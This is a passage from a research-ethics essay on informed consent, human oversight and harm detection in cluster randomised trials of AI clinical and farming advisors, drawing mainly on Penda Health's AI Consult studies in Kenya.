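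Restricting the service for people because they can't read would be insulting, and reading ability is a poor guide to whether someone can explain what could go wrong. Organisers should therefore base the restriction on the teach-back answers and let people try again whenever they like. Even then, neighbours may notice who got the restricted service, and field workers may coach people to pass.

For dangers such as poisoning or the loss of a whole harvest, it's simpler and fairer to protect everyone in the first season, whatever their answers. This means the organisers can't see what happens when farmers act on the machine's doses alone. If the agronomists' checks show that those doses are safe, the organisers can lift the restriction later and then ask each farmer again whether she agrees.

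## Consent when the AI reaches people through a clinic or a village

A farmer who phones an AI advisor knows that she is using something new, but in a cluster trial the person at risk may never find out that an AI was involved. Suppose researchers give an AI tool to half the nurses in a clinic, chosen at random, and a mother brings in a feverish child. She sees whichever nurse is free. The nurse types notes, reads the software's comments on a screen that the mother can't see, and prescribes a drug. The researchers assigned the nurses to groups rather than the mother, and nobody has asked for her consent.

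In one arm of the Ethiopian FarmerChat trial, farmers too might hear the app's advice only from a government adviser they already know.

### Assignment, advice and data

Researchers could ask a person in a cluster trial to consent to having her group randomly assigned to a trial arm, to receiving the AI's advice, and to letting the researchers collect data about her.

Consent to the assignment usually matters less than consent to the intervention or to data collection. Researchers often assign villages before they know who lives there. *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?* (McRae, Weijer and colleagues, 2011) argues that this is acceptable if researchers approach people at the earliest opportunity, before any intervention or data collection starts. A woman whose village is assigned the AI can then turn it down before anything has happened to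 her. The argument fails if the assignment itself takes something away, for example by closing the human helpline in half the districts.

*Informed consent in cluster randomised trials*, a guide for researchers and ethics committees, bases consent to an intervention on the unit that receives it, not the unit that is randomised. If researchers randomise whole villages but each farmer gets her own access to a phone line, each farmer can accept or refuse it, as in any other trial. A patient can't opt out of her clinic's record system in the same way, but she can nearly always refuse an interview or a follow-up call. Researchers can therefore ask for consent to data collection separately, even when they can't offer a choice about the AI.

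A mother who visits the clinic may not count as a participant in the trial. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) gives 15 recommendations from a consensus process with 19 experts. It defines participants as people who are the intended recipients of an intervention, whose surroundings the researchers deliberately change, with whom researchers interact to collect data, or about whom researchers obtain identifiable private information. When researchers train nurses in better practice, the statement counts the nurses as participants but usually not their patients, because a trained nurse still has to act in her patients' interests and follow professional standards.

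This reasoning does not fit an AI advisor well. A course on malaria changes what a nurse knows, whereas the AI comments on a particular child's treatment, using what the mother has just told the nurse. The nurse is still loyal to the child, but her loyalty protects the child only if she notices when the comment is wrong. Organisers should therefore treat the mother as a participant, even where a committee could lawfully decide otherwise.

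### When a committee can waive consent

Many ethics committees in poorer countries use the *International ethical guidelines for health-related research involving humans* (2016), published by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). Under these guidelines, a committee may alter or waive consent if the research would not be feasible otherwise, has important social value and poses no more than minimal risk. Before waiving consent completely, the committee must look for an altered version that still lets people understand the general nature of the study and decide whether to join. Weijer and colleagues require researchers to show infeasibility and minimal risk.

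CIOMS notes that researchers may seek a waiver or an altered consent to keep the comparison group from hearing about the intervention and looking for it elsewhere. But Weijer and colleagues prefer that researchers still ask for consent and conceal only which arm a person is in. Their rule is better for an AI advisor, because a farmer who doesn't know about the test can't be careful with advice that a neighbour passes on.

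Minimal risk means roughly the risk of daily life. For a farm labourer, daily life may include mixing pesticide with bare hands. Taken literally, the standard would let researchers expose people to more danger if their lives are already more dangerous, so a committee should compare the trial's risks with those of a reasonably safe life. By that comparison, unchecked advice about pesticide doses, loans or a sick infant would carry more than minimal risk.

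Researchers skip consent more often than these rules allow. *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials*, a survey of trials published between 2014 and 2019, found that 85% obtained consent and 7% reported a waiver or no consent. Cluster trials were less likely to obtain it, even when the intervention targeted neither the whole cluster nor its professionals as a group. The reasons researchers gave for not obtaining consent fell short of the international minimum. London, Taljaard and Weijer (2020), in *Loopholes in the Research Ethics System?*, argue that assigning groups does not by itself make a waiver easier to justify. *Cluster‐Randomized Trials in Emergency Care Research* recommends a separate justification for each level at which researchers want a waiver, and it rejects a real-world design as a sufficient reason.

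The Ottawa Statement is being revised. *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement* (Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues, 2025) identified 24 matters that need new or clearer guidance, including what counts as minimal risk and when researchers may enrol people who haven't opted out. The update was still forthcoming in January 2026, according to the review *Identifying ethical issues in stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials*. It should also draw on views from a wider range of countries. *Ethical issues in cluster randomized trials conducted in low- and middle-income countries* reports that the statement's original writers acknowledged underrepresenting views from low- and middle-income countries.

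### Two studies in the same Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs private clinics in Nairobi, mostly in low- and middle-income areas. It has hosted two large studies of AI Consult, which checks clinicians' notes and warns them of possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports the first, a rollout to half the clinicians. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report the second, a formal trial, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Both studies assigned clinicians at random, and Amref Health Africa's ethics committee approved both.

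| | Rollout, 30 January to 18 April 2025 | Trial, 22 April to 16 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What patients agreed to | The clinics' general form, which covers research on data without identifiers, and follow-up calls | This particular trial, in writing, before the consultation |
| What patients heard about AI | Nothing, as far as the published account of consent shows | That a tool incorporating AI would assist clinicians |
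| How many agreed | Patients in 40,745 of 52,409 eligible visits (78%) | 10,591 of 10,913 eligible patients (97%); 322 declined |
| What clinicians agreed to in writing | An anonymous survey | The trial |

At Penda, the study that properly asked for consent kept a larger share of people than the rollout did, although supporters of waivers often argue that asking would lose too many. The comparison is imperfect, because the trial had already excluded people who wouldn't or couldn't take follow-up calls, and the rollout paper doesn't explain why the general form was missing for 11,664 visits. Still, 322 refusals are far too few to ruin a trial of that size.

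A low refusal rate doesn't show that people chose freely, because a sick person in a waiting room may agree out of worry about annoying the clinic. Neither paper reports patients' literacy, so the 97% can't show how many people who cannot read would agree after a proper spoken explanation.

In both the rollout and the trial, patients had control over their data but little or no control over the use of AI in their care. During the rollout, the analysis excluded patients without a general consent form, but they could still see a clinician who was using the AI. In the trial, the software was also on or off for each clinician, not each patient, and the paper describes no way to turn it off for someone who had declined.

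### Was the rollout routine improvement?

Penda and OpenAI, which makes the model behind the tool and funded the study, called the rollout a quality improvement study. The committee required no further consent from patients because their care did not differ from what they would have received during the phased rollout anyway, the clinics already collected all the data, and the analysts worked without identifiers.

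These are respectable reasons. Clinics routinely change their software without asking patients. Penda had used an earlier version since February 2024, and its staff found no harmful advice when they audited 100 cases. Clinicians kept the final decision. Because the researchers received data without identifiers, the patients might not have counted as participants under the Ottawa Statement.

*Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions* also argues, more broadly, that there is little wrong with randomising the order of a rollout if every site will get the programme and they can't all get it at once. Goldstein and colleagues report that Watson and colleagues would limit ethical review of government programmes to what the researchers control. Weijer and Taljaard reply that a government working with researchers to randomise districts is no longer running its programme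 as usual, and that review exists to protect participants whoever is in charge.

The dates at Penda favour the second view. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) publicly described the coming trial in March, during the rollout. The trial began four days after the rollout period ended, and half the clinicians in it again worked without the tool. So Penda was not simply giving the tool to everyone as fast as it could, and whether the tool helped patients was an open research question. The committee's first reason is also close to circular, because the care that patients "would otherwise receive" already included the AI the study was meant to assess.

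Weijer and colleagues regard cluster trials of quality improvement as research that needs ethical review, because the trials are designed to produce knowledge that applies elsewhere. Penda's rollout of the tool received that review. "Routine improvement" fairly described Penda's decision to introduce the tool, but not a randomised study of it with OpenAI.

A committee could reasonably call it impracticable to get a signed form from every patient in the rollout. There were 52,409 eligible visits in 79 days at 15 clinics, or about 44 per clinic per day. The trial's research assistants obtained about 8 consents per clinic per day, so written consent on the scale of the rollout would have taken over five times as much recruiting.

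A clinician could have told patients in ten seconds, "A computer program checks my notes for mistakes. I make the decisions. Would you like me to turn it off?" This works for someone who can't read the poster in the waiting room. Engineers would have to build a switch for individual patients, and some clinicians would forget to ask. But the committee could have required this notice without threatening the study, so giving patients no notice at all is hard to defend.

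### Chiefs, cooperatives, employers and husbands

A gatekeeper is someone who can speak for a group, such as a village chief or the head of a clinic. Weijer and colleagues allow gatekeepers to enrol a group if their position gives them that authority and the members recognise it. CIOMS also requires that the authority cover the same kind of decision outside research. A cooperative's chair who already chooses its advice line can therefore let researchers test an AI on that line, but a chief who settles land disputes has no obvious authority over how much pesticide a household uses.

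A gatekeeper cannot consent on behalf of a competent adult. *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials* rejects such proxy consent because a gatekeeper rarely knows each member's values and past decisions. For the same reason, landlords in the Nairobi water experiment could not consent for their tenants.

A local leader's permission can easily turn into pressure to take part. If a chief introduces the field team at a public meeting and watches who steps forward, a villager who needs his help with a land claim can hardly refuse. The team should get his permission to work in the village, then talk to each person out of his hearing and never tell him who declined. A cooperative may control seed and credit, so its officers shouldn't recruit members or learn who has joined. Nobody should be paid for each person enrolled.

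Gatekeepers can also block a good trial for bad reasons. Goldstein and colleagues cite a worry that health administrators will refuse research that might expose weaknesses in their services. A chief who sells pesticide might turn away an advisor that tells farmers to spray less. The organisers can ask to consult more of the village, but they can't override his refusal if his authority is genuine.

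Employers have power over the intermediaries. The *International ethical guidelines for health-related research involving humans* (2016) warn that subordinates may agree to take part because they hope for favours or fear retaliation, and require the protocol to describe how researchers will protect them. During the rollout, Penda's managers showed each clinician with the tool how often he or she left serious warnings unresolved, and how that compared with colleagues. This may be good management, but it makes it awkward for clinicians to decline to take part.

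Van der Graaf and colleagues think it should not be easy for health professionals to refuse research meant to improve care. Weijer and Taljaard answer that such research can expose professionals' poor performance and damage their reputations, so they need the same right to refuse. Their answer is more convincing where one company employs the clinician, owns the tool and helps to run the study. Someone outside management should ask for consent, and the researchers should not share individual clinicians' scores unless a patient is in danger. In the later trial, 570 patients who had agreed to take part saw a clinician who had not agreed, and the researchers had to record each case as a departure from the protocol.

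Some women live where custom requires a husband's permission to join a study. His permission may supplement hers but can't replace it. A field worker should speak to the woman first, in private. If she doesn't want to join, nobody needs to ask him, and the team shouldn't tell him that she refused. If she wants to join and he objects, the decision is still hers, but she has to live with his reaction after the team leaves. The team should tell her plainly how he might find out that she joined, and give her time to judge whether the advisor is worth risking a quarrel or worse.

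### Shared phones

Agweyu and colleagues excluded patients they could not contact afterwards. In a village, the same rule would exclude many people who borrow a phone, often women. Including them is also difficult, because the advisor identifies users by phone number and cannot tell who is using a borrowed phone.

On a shared phone, the next caller may be a sister-in-law who has never heard of the trial. Each call should open with a short spoken notice and ask whether the caller has joined the trial. If she hasn't, the system should connect her to the existing helpline without recording her, or offer to have a field worker contact her. An advisor that remembers earlier calls also has to keep each person's history separate. Otherwise, it may use what a man said yesterday to advise a pregnant woman today, and recommend a medicine that is dangerous for her.

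Follow-up calls can reveal a participant's private information. If a researcher calls to ask about "your infection" and her husband answers, the trial has done harm even though the AI made no mistake. The participant should choose a time for the call and a spoken code word, and the researcher should not mention health, debt or the trial until she says it. Text messages are worse, because they stay on the phone and someone else may have to read them to her.

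### Neighbours and labourers

Some of the people at risk never speak to the advisor, the intermediary or the researchers. Goldstein and colleagues give the example of a trial that released mosquitoes to control dengue. People who gave blood samples were participants, but others living nearby met none of the criteria for participants, even though the mosquitoes could reach them too. The philosopher Jonathan Kimmelman calls such people research bystanders and argues that researchers owe them protection. The Ottawa Statement offers no clear mechanism for protecting them.

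In a farming trial, the most important bystander is the labourer who sprays the field. The farmer consents to the trial, but the labourer breathes in the pesticide at the dose the advisor recommends. He may not know that the instruction came from a machine, and he could lose a day's pay by objecting. Organisers can identify him in advance by asking every farmer at enrolment who does the spraying. They can then explain the trial to him, provide gloves and a mask, and give him a number to call. If they want to interview him or test his blood, he becomes a participant and must consent. If they can't reach the labourers, the advisor shouldn't give unchecked pesticide doses.

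Neighbours who pick up the advice second-hand are harder to find. A woman who sees a healthy crop may copy the dose without knowing which crop or container size it was meant for, or that the advice was experimental. The organisers cannot get consent from everyone who might overhear, but they can announce the trial at village meetings and on local radio, including in comparison villages, and have the advisor repeat with each dose that it applies only to that crop and product. Some farmers in the comparison villages will then look for the advisor, so the organisers should recruit enough people to allow for that.

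### Who must agree, and to what

The organisers should first list everyone whose health, crop, money or private information the trial could affect. For each person, they should ask separately about the assignment, the advice and the data, and write down what refusing would change.

| Person | What the organisers need | When they can do without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse or farm adviser who uses the AI | Consent to use it and to let researchers study his or her work | Rarely, and never because a manager has agreed |
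| Patient or farmer advised through that worker | Consent to the advice and, separately, to data collection | If asking is impracticable, the risk is minimal and she still hears about the AI |
| Person who uses the advisor directly | Full consent, with a check of understanding | Almost never, because the phone line can ask her |
| Another user of the same phone | Her own consent before she gets advice | Never; she can use the existing service instead |
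| Chief, cooperative or employer | Permission to work with the group | If the trial doesn't substantially affect the group's interests |
| Husband | Nothing, unless the woman wants him to take part in the decision | Always |
| Labourer who carries out the advice | An explanation and a real chance to refuse; consent if researchers collect data from him | Only if the advice puts him at no more than minimal risk |
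| Neighbour who may copy the advice | Public notice and a limit on dangerous advice | Consent is impossible, so the limit has to protect her |

Before requesting a waiver, the organisers should try a spoken script, a shorter explanation, or consent that conceals only which arm the person is in. If none of these is workable, the committee can consider waiving only the element of consent that causes the difficulty. It should refuse if the advice could damage someone's health or harvest, or if the trial removes a service she now has. It should also refuse if the organisers' only reason is that they assigned groups rather than individuals, that a chief agreed, that many of the people can't read, or that too many might say no.

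## Whether a health worker or farm adviser protects the participant

People who argue for leaving a nurse's patients out of the consent process assume that the nurse will catch the AI's mistakes, and organisers often assume the same. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Penda's leaders felt confident enough to give AI Consult to half their clinicians partly because clinicians made every final decision. Researchers can test this assumption by counting how much bad advice clinicians let through, as they have at Penda.

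### How AI Consult works

In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians pressed a button for advice, chose what kind they wanted, and got a written reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that clinicians were using it in 47% of visits after eight months, and that some skipped it when they felt sure of a case. People who feel sure can still be wrong, so the second version, from January 2025, runs automatically.

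The software checks the record while the clinician fills it in. Each time the clinician moves on from one of the main fields, such as diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to the language model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns and appears as a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red means a serious concern and appears as a pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before going on. The clinician can then change the plan or leave it unchanged.

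NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the tool at its best. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, where she heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. The alert helped Njeri correct her own mistake, but clinicians can protect patients from the software only if they also notice when it is wrong.

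### How much harmful advice gets through

An intermediary acts as a filter, and two numbers determine how much harm passes through it:

harm passed on = share of advice that is harmful × share of harmful advice accepted

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 records from visits between July and September 2024 in which clinicians had used the button version of the system to ask for the most detailed kind of advice. They found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%). Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42, so it reached the final notes in 67 of the 115 (58%).

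115/1,469 × 67/115 = 67/1,469 ≈ 4.6%

The clinicians stopped fewer than half of the harmful recommendations, but the tool also removed a risk from the clinician's own notes in 118 records, fully in 67 and partly in 51. By that count it did more good than harm, but a needless cough medicine counts the same as a missed pregnancy test in a woman with abdominal pain. Also, most of the patients who benefited were not the ones put at risk. The 118 records are a good reason to use the tool, but they don't show that clinicians can filter out its harmful advice.

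Agweyu and colleagues also calculate that clinicians acted on only 22% of the helpful advice. They probably followed bad advice more often because it often required no change of plan, whereas helpful advice usually did. A later audit of the cases rated as major safety concerns found that in many of them the AI had endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's notes. The 58% figure therefore overstates how often the AI led clinicians astray, but when the AI endorsed a clinician's choice of the wrong drug, neither protected the patient.

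The ratings were also partly subjective, and one reviewer accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns. Follow-up found no patient who had been harmed. The 4.6% figure is a rough estimate for one model in one well-equipped private network.

In the later randomised trial, which used the traffic-light version, Agweyu and colleagues had experts rate the advice in 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged 918 to be safe or mostly safe, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 unsafe. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. If they followed the 42 worst-rated alerts as often as the rest, they acted on some bad advice in about 3.2% of red alerts (4.2% × 77%).

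The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. The advice was safe or mostly safe in at least 634 of those cases, so most of the unjustified responses must have been failures to act fully on sound advice. Organisers who respond to the review by telling clinicians to distrust the tool could therefore make care worse. Patients need clinicians to tell good advice from bad, which is much harder than becoming more or less trusting of the tool.

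The filter calculation also leaves out false reassurance. During the earlier rollout, independent physicians who reviewed clinicians' notes found a treatment error in about a third of visits where AI Consult's last check of the treatment was green. The physicians often disagreed with one another, so the exact share is uncertain, but a green check clearly doesn't mean that the treatment is right.

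### Why people accept wrong advice

People tend to defer to a machine even when they have reason to doubt it, which psychologists call automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions for half the doctors. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

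The comparison group in Pakistan had correct AI advice, so the 14 points include both the benefit the other doctors missed and the damage from the errors. But bad advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI suggestions pushed accuracy well below what people achieved unaided. The review also reports that people defer more when an answer is hard to check, and that showing the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers.

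The risk may be smaller in real clinics than in these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who didn't, and found no detectable difference. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't rule out occasional lapses, and the notes could also have been similar because doctors barely used the chatbot.

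Checking advice also takes time. In Penda's rollout, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, though the later trial found almost no difference. An extra 3.4 minutes per visit would add more than an hour and a half to the day of a clinician who sees 30 patients. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after sending the patient to the pharmacy, so the alert arrived after they had explained the treatment, when they would have been embarrassed to take it back.

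Clinicians who see too many warnings stop reading them, a problem called alert fatigue. In an early version of AI Consult, acknowledging a red alert could set off another check and pop-up. Penda fixed that fault and made the tool more lenient about gaps in the patient's history. Raising the threshold for an alert makes each one more believable, but more real problems go unflagged. Designers can't avoid this trade-off, but they can choose which problems should always trigger an alert.

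Managers can also weaken the protection a health worker provides. Penda ranked clinicians by how often they left red alerts unresolved. Together with coaching and a more reliable tool, the ranking cut the share of visits with unresolved red alerts from between 35% and 40% to 20%. This was a sensible response to clinicians who were ignoring good advice, and the tool's effect on treatment errors grew over the same period. But the measure counts a clinician who rightly rejects an unsafe alert the same as one who never reads it. By the end, the clinicians with the lowest rates left no red alerts unresolved. They may have learned to avoid the mistakes that trigger alerts, or they may have stopped overruling the tool. If about one red alert in 25 is unsafe or inappropriate, managers should worry about clinicians who never leave one unresolved.

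Newer models than GPT-4o probably give harmful advice less often, but clinicians may accept a larger share of that harmful advice, because people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. If a better model halved the share of harmful advice from 7.8% to 3.9%, but clinicians came to accept all of it, the harmful advice passed on to participants would fall only from 4.6% to 3.9%, and clinicians would no longer protect participants from any of it.

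### Workers with less training

A Penda clinical officer has three years of training and a year's supervised internship, with a laboratory on site and colleagues nearby. Many intermediaries in rural trials have much less training and support. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Few real AI advisors are wrong so often, but the gap between the two groups is worrying for trials that rely on the least trained staff. Health workers in Kano also barely distinguished good advice from bad, although the researchers had taught them to expect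 flaws.

A community health worker should not necessarily overrule the advisor whenever she disagrees with it. Rutunda and colleagues found that, in Rwanda, language models gave better answers to health workers' questions than local doctors did. If an advisor is wrong in 5 cases out of 100, and a worker overrules it in 20 cases, including 3 of those 5, she stops 3 mistakes but replaces sound advice 17 times, and her own plan may be worse in many of those 17 cases. Telling her to use her judgement is not a safeguard unless someone has measured how good her judgement is.

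A health worker is most useful where she has information that the AI advisor lacks. Penda's clinicians noticed when the tool mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic or recommended a drug that Kenyan pharmacies don't stock. The reviewers found that it had read "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. A village health worker could catch errors like these, and she can also see that a child is limp or that a family has no way to reach the hospital. She is much less likely to notice a wrong dose for an illness she has never treated, and those are the illnesses for which she most needs the advisor.

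A worker may also make bad advice more persuasive. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries* reports that reviewers in a Nigerian study rated health workers' answers as more accurate and empathetic when ChatGPT had helped write them. Reviewers without clinical training also found the assisted answers more trustworthy. If an assisted answer is wrong, the patient hears kind, confident wording from someone she already trusts, so she has even less reason to question it.

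All these measurements come from medicine, so applying them to farm advisers takes some guesswork. An adviser who knows the district may recognise a pest that the farmer has described badly, and he can compare a recommended dose with the product label in seconds. But he has no laboratory nearby to test a sick plant, and he may not learn for weeks whether the advice worked. He also has hundreds of farmers to serve, which leaves little time to check anything. The Ethiopian FarmerChat trial could measure how well such advisers catch errors by giving them practice questions with known errors in the answers.

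When a farmer or patient uses the advisor directly, she has to judge its advice herself. iatroX's *ChatGPT Health Under-Triaged 52% of Emergencies* describes a test of OpenAI's consumer health service on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions. In about half of the emergencies, the service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. A nurse might overrule advice to wait until morning, but a mother alone with the phone would be less likely to, because she probably called to find out whether she should wait.

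### Making the safeguard real

A protocol that gives the clinician the final decision should also state what share of harmful advice clinicians accept. Organisers can measure this before the trial with practice cases that contain planted errors. About 100 such errors, spread across the workers, would be enough to estimate the share to within roughly ten percentage points. If workers accept most of the errors, the ethics committee should judge the trial as if participants were receiving the AI's advice directly.

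The same cases can be used for training. General lessons about AI's limits didn't protect the doctors in Pakistan, so workers should practise on mistakes this advisor has made, in their working language. This may not work either, so the team should repeat the test with new errors a few months later. A printed table of safe doses may help more than another lecture, because people defer less when an answer is easy to check.

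Workers also need to be able to overrule the AI advisor without being penalized. Managers shouldn't rank them by how often they follow its advice. Instead, an outside expert can review a sample of cases where workers followed the advice and a sample where they rejected it, and judge whether each decision was right. Giving a reason for rejecting an alert should take only a few seconds, or tired workers will accept the alert to save time.

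Restricting what the advisor may recommend lowers the first number in the calculation, so this protection doesn't depend on anyone's vigilance. In the review of 1,469 records, 54 of the 115 harmful outputs involved an inappropriate medicine. Banning all advice on medicines would prevent these, but it would also remove much of the benefit, since inappropriate medicines were the most common danger in the clinicians' own notes too. A better rule for a health worker's tool might let it flag a drug she has chosen but not propose a new one. The tool could still lead her to drop a drug the patient needs, so the team would have to test that rule as well.

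For the most dangerous questions, the advisor should hand the caller to a competent person before it gives any advice. Suppose that it correctly hands over four-fifths of the questions that would otherwise get a harmful answer, that the person answers them safely, and that the other numbers match those in the Kenyan review. The harm passed on is then

7.8% × 20% × 58% ≈ 0.9%.

Getting the same result from the clinicians alone would mean cutting the share of harmful advice they accept from 58% to about 12%.

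The triggers for handing a call to a person should be fixed and broad, such as any mention of a sick infant, a swallowed chemical, a pesticide dose or a new loan. The person who takes over should hear the caller's own account before seeing what the AI would have said, because a tired nurse or agronomist can easily defer to the AI.

Having a person answer calls costs money. If 1,000 farmers each call ten times in a season and 5% of calls need a person, that makes 500 calls, or 125 hours of work at 15 minutes each. Many of those calls will come at once when a pest arrives, and people also fall ill at night. If the organisers can't pay for someone to answer at night, the advisor should respond to night calls about a sick infant with a clinician-approved recording of the danger signs and directions to the nearest open clinic, rather than assess the infant itself.

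## Finding out who is being harmed

Some bad advice will get through even if the advisor passes the most dangerous questions to a person. If people act on harmful advice after 0.9% of their questions, 1,000 farmers who each ask ten questions in a season will act on it about 90 times. The organisers have to find those farmers, preferably while a doctor, an agronomist or a lender can still help them.

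### What counts as harm, and when it shows

For each kind of harm, organisers need an early sign that staff can check. A child whom the advisor should have sent to hospital may be critically ill within two days. A farmer who used the wrong dose may not know what she has lost until harvest, and a trader who borrowed on bad advice may not miss a repayment until the third or fourth. In both of these cases, the trial may be over before the harm is visible.

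| Harm | When it becomes plain | Early sign | When to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sick person reaches hospital too late | Hours to days | She is drowsy, cannot drink or is getting worse | The next day, and again on day 3 |
| Someone takes the wrong medicine | Days to weeks | The medicine does not suit her illness, age or pregnancy | Within a day or two |
| Pesticide poisons the person spraying | Hours | Headache, vomiting or blurred vision | The evening after spraying |
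| A crop fails | At harvest | The dose she mixed does not match the label, or leaves scorch | Within a week of spraying |
| A borrower cannot repay | Months | She misses an instalment, or sells an animal to pay it | Each due date |
| A business earns less than it would have | Months, if ever | She has cut prices or bought advertising, and sales have not risen | After two to four weeks |

Early signs of harm are a reason to look closer, but they are not proof. Scorched leaves may recover, and a trader may miss an instalment because she paid for a funeral.

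The definition of harm also has to cover the advisor's failures to help. During Penda's rollout of AI Consult, staff filed safety reports about seven patients whose clinicians had the tool, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. In three of these cases the software had failed to catch the clinician's mistake: a wrong diagnosis of peptic ulcer in a child, a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy, and an overlooked positive test for a stomach infection. The reviewers concluded that the AI had not actively caused harm. That is fair, but if a trial records only advice that made things worse, its organisers won't learn how often people relied on the advisor and it failed to help. Counting every miss as harm, though, would make even an advisor that caught nine mistakes in ten look dangerous. Organisers can record harmful advice and missed mistakes separately, and compare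 patients' outcomes with those in the other arm.

The result also depends on who does the judging. Penda's early audit found nothing harmful in the 99 outputs that its own team could assess, whereas the Kenyan doctors' later review put the rate at 7.8%. If that had been the true rate in Penda's audit, the chance of a clean result would have been

(1 − 0.078)⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0003,

or about one in 3,000. The later review covered only the most detailed kind of advice, and the software may have changed in between, but the two teams probably also disagreed about what "harmful" means. People who work for neither the developer nor the clinic should therefore help write the definitions and should judge the cases.

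### Why complaints find so few people

Suppose that 2,000 people use an advisor and that it harms 1% of them, or 20 people. If 30% of those 20 connect their loss with the advice, and 20% of those who do so report it, the organisers can expect

20 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 1.2 reports.

There is also a 29% chance that they receive none at all. Now suppose that staff phone everyone, reach 90%, and recognise 70% of the cases among the people they reach. They will find

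20 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 12.6,

or about 13 people.

These percentages are invented, but there is a real reason to expect calls to find more harm than complaints do. A farmer has to suspect the advice before complaining about it, but only has to describe what happened when staff call. The calls will also produce false alarms. If 5% of the unharmed people staff reach mention something that looks like harm, staff will have to separate about 90 false alarms from the 13 real cases.

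Reaching 90% is difficult. In Penda's rollout, calls on day 8 reached only 38.5% of the patients in the AI group. At that rate, the calls in the example would find about five of the 20. The people in the worst trouble may also be the least likely to answer, because they are in hospital or have sold the phone. If half of the 20 don't answer, the calls will find only seven, even with an overall response rate of 90%.

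Waiting for staff to report problems may not work much better. Any Penda employee could file a safety report, but staff filed only 12 during the rollout, which covered nearly 40,000 visits over ten weeks. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes judged that roughly half of the visits contained a treatment error. Most such errors do no lasting damage, but 12 reports is still very few for that many visits.

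Patients can also be content with bad treatment. Those who received an inappropriate medicine during the rollout were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). The researchers ran this comparison after the fact, so it should be read with some caution. They suggest that patients judged their care by whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. Organisers who tracked only complaints and repeat visits might conclude that needless antibiotics had worked well.

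### Calls, visits, logs, records and local monitors

Spoken check-in calls should be the main way of finding harm, with other methods to cover what they miss. The caller should ask about events, such as whether anyone in the household has gone to a clinic since Monday, or how many bottle caps of pesticide went into the tank. Asking whether people are satisfied is much less useful. Staff also have to ask the comparison group the same questions at the same times, or they will find more harm among AI users simply because they looked harder there. The calls reduce privacy because a stranger hears about a family's illnesses and debts, and anyone standing near a shared phone may hear too.

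A visitor can find problems that a participant doesn't know she has. A farmer who can't read the label can show the container, and an agronomist may recognise chemical damage that the farmer had blamed on the sun. In Kano, health workers nearly always thought the AI had helped, but Abaluck and colleagues found little sign that it had once physicians had examined the same patients. Visits are expensive, so organisers should first visit people who don't answer the phone, and then a random sample of the others to find problems that didn't come up in the calls. Neighbours will notice the visitor, though, and may guess the reason for the visit.

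Conversation logs show dangerous advice within minutes, before anyone has had time to act on it. There are usually too many messages to read (Penda's AI produced over 8,000 responses a day), so software has to pick out the suspicious ones. People should read those, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how much the software misses. This reduces participants' privacy. When Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested an AI business adviser in Kenya for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, two people read all 4,810 messages from its users, including one from a business owner asking how to quit smoking. Reviewers should see messages without names or phone numbers, and the organisers should delete the logs on a fixed date.

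Clinic and loan records cover people who never answer the phone. Penda could count unplanned return visits for every patient in the rollout. The rates were 6.0% with the AI and 6.2% without it, too close to tell apart. But that count misses patients who go to another clinic or die at home, and a loan from a neighbour leaves no record. Linking records to participants also requires knowing who they are, and even notes that should be anonymous can identify people. Penda trained its clinicians to leave names out, but its data team still found possible identifiers in about 5 notes per 10,000. With loans, information should pass only from the lender to the trial, since a lender who learns that a borrower is struggling may refuse her next loan.

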